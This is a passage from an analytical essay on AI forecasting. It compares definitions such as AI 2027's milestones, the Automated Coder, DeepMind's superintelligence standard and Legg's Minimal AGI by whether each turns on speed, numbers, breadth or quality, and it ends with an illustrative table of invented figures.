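Forecasts would be more useful if they also gave a third number, the amount of thinking a system could use, measured in years of an expert's work. Forecasters could then compare that amount with the human thinking it replaced. If a system used ten expert-years of thinking to outdo 1,000 expert-years of human work, its speed or number of copies would not explain the result. The system's thinking might be better, or people in large groups might just waste much of their effort. Measuring a machine's thinking in expert-years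 would be hard, though, because the words it writes are only a crude guide to how much thinking it has done.

### From superhuman coders to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, specifies more of the profile. It describes an AI company that passes four milestones within about a year:

| Milestone | What the system can do | Defined mainly by |
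|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work in AI research, faster and in many copies | Speed and numbers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best researcher's work, faster and in many copies | Speed and numbers, over more tasks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | Quality in one field |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | Quality and breadth |

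The forecast behind the scenario gives figures for the first. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Only the time taken to finish a task counts, so a system that writes code slowly but makes no mistakes could qualify. If the copies' work added up perfectly, they would do the work of at least 900 engineers for every human engineer at the company. The system would not have to write any program that a good engineer could not.

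In its later model, the project replaced this milestone with the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is easier to understand and concerns a choice a company could face. But it gives less information about the AI's profile, because the company might prefer the AI for being faster, cheaper or better.

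The methods for dating the Automated Coder don't fill the gap. The project first relied on METR's time horizons, but Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles and extend the trend. For example, an uplift of 1.5 gives a figure of 0.5, which after three doublings becomes 4, or an uplift of 5. They have also tried using AI companies' revenue. Uplift and revenue are sensible measures of usefulness, but engineers can become five times as fast even if neither they nor the AI has better ideas.

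The later milestones require a measure of quality, which the model bases on differences among people. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence must meet a similar standard on virtually all cognitive tasks, with the median professional as the starting point. The model counts "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as part of a researcher's ability and measures it by how much progress each experiment yields.

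Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median one. If we measure the gap as a ratio, one step is a factor of four. The superintelligent researcher has to be two steps beyond the best person, and so get 16 times as much from each experiment. With this definition, forecasters at least know what "vastly better" would look like in a laboratory's records.

One weakness is that the unit depends on how many researchers the company has. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the best mathematician in a group gets better as the group grows, from an average person to an Einstein. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 researchers is typically more than one and a half times as far above the median as the best of 40. The same machine could then count as superintelligent at a small company but not at a large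 one.

A second weakness is that a rival could make up for the machine's better taste by running 16 times as many experiments. By the practical definition, the machine has quality only if nobody can run that many. This may well be true in AI research, because experiments on the largest models already take up much of the available computing power. The model therefore measures something real, but it comes closer to measuring how much computing power better judgement can replace than to measuring ideas beyond human reach.

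### DeepMind's standard and Legg's estimate

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so on virtually all tasks. It should also need less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A system that only matched human experts at everything would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

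The imaginary experts may use only technology and knowledge from 2010. Without a limit like this, they could always win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A fixed date also stops the standard from rising as people get better tools. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected this definition partly because people with AI help might keep contributing until machines were far more advanced.

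The standard is very high, but speed and numbers alone could meet it on some tasks. If 20,000 experts could solve a problem in ten years just by thinking, 20,000 equally able and well-organised copies running slightly more than ten times as fast would solve it in under a year, without better ideas. But by Amdahl's law, a project that spends more than a tenth of its time waiting for experiments can't go ten times faster, however quickly anyone thinks. A superintelligence would have to do without most of the experiments, and that may well require higher-quality thinking. The time limit could therefore be the hardest part of the standard to meet.

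Nobody can run the comparison, because the 20,000 experts don't exist. The nearest substitute would be a list of problems that large fields tried hard but failed to solve between 2010 and 2020. Those fields were never well coordinated, so solving the problems would be necessary for superintelligence but not sufficient.

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the report, has also made a forecast for a much lower standard. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. "Full AGI", in his terms, would also cover what exceptional people achieve, such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Minimal AGI therefore requires breadth without large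 gaps, but the definition doesn't specify how fast the agent would be, how many copies could run or whether it would have ideas that people could not.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also defines AGI by breadth, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but puts the chance of it by 2027 at only 25% and reaches 50% in 2034. Some of the difference from Legg's 65% must be real disagreement, and the two estimates were made at different times. But an ordinary adult could not do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which include tax law and structural engineering, so someone could accept both figures without contradiction.

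### One date and four kinds of AGI

The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Suppose AGI arrives on 1 January 2030. In the basic version, a company has 1,000 systems that work at human speed and are as able as good professionals in software, biology and mathematics. Four other versions each change one thing:

- **Faster:** every system thinks 100 times as fast.
- **More numerous:** the company has 100,000 systems instead of 1,000.
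- **Broader:** the systems are also competent at nearly every other desk job, from contract law to purchasing.
- **Better:** the systems sometimes have ideas that professionals would not reach in practice.

Suppose also that waiting takes up 5% of a software project, half of a project in laboratory science and none of the work on a theoretical problem. On any single project, 100 times as many copies do ten times as much thinking, in line with the square-root rule for adding workers. By the end of 2031, a forecaster should then expect roughly this:

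| | Software | Laboratory science | An unsolved theoretical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | A ten-year project takes about seven months | About four years' progress in two | Solved if the basic version would have needed up to 200 years |
| More numerous | A ten-year project takes about 17 months, or 100 times as many projects go ahead at the normal pace | About 3.6 years' progress in two on one project, and many more projects if there are laboratories for them | Solved if the basic version would have needed up to 20 years |
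| Broader | Normal pace, but good programs for trades that few programmers understand | Slightly faster, with fewer delays over orders and paperwork | Solved only if the missing method comes from a field the basic version did not know |
| Better | Mostly normal output, with a few much better algorithms | About 2.7 years' progress in two, if better choices make half of the experiments unnecessary | Possibly solved even if the basic version would have needed thousands of years |

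Progress in laboratory science would be a poor way to tell which version had arrived. Ordinary variation in the pace of research could easily hide the difference between 2.7 and four years' progress. A biologist could not judge how intelligent the machines were from seeing either little change by 2032 or a doubling of progress.

Software would better distinguish faster AI from more numerous AI. Faster systems would finish one enormous program surprisingly soon, while more numerous systems would produce many ordinary programs. Breadth would show mainly in jobs outside the table, and probably not by 2032. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 25% chance that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them.

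The theoretical problem would be the best test for quality, but only if the machines solved it. If the basic version would have needed 500 years, neither the hundredfold speed nor the extra copies would be enough to explain the solution. Failure would prove little, because a system that sometimes has better ideas may not have the one this problem needs. The test also depends on somebody's estimate of how long the problem would otherwise have taken. Specialists should write down their estimates before 2030, since almost any proof looks easier once it exists.
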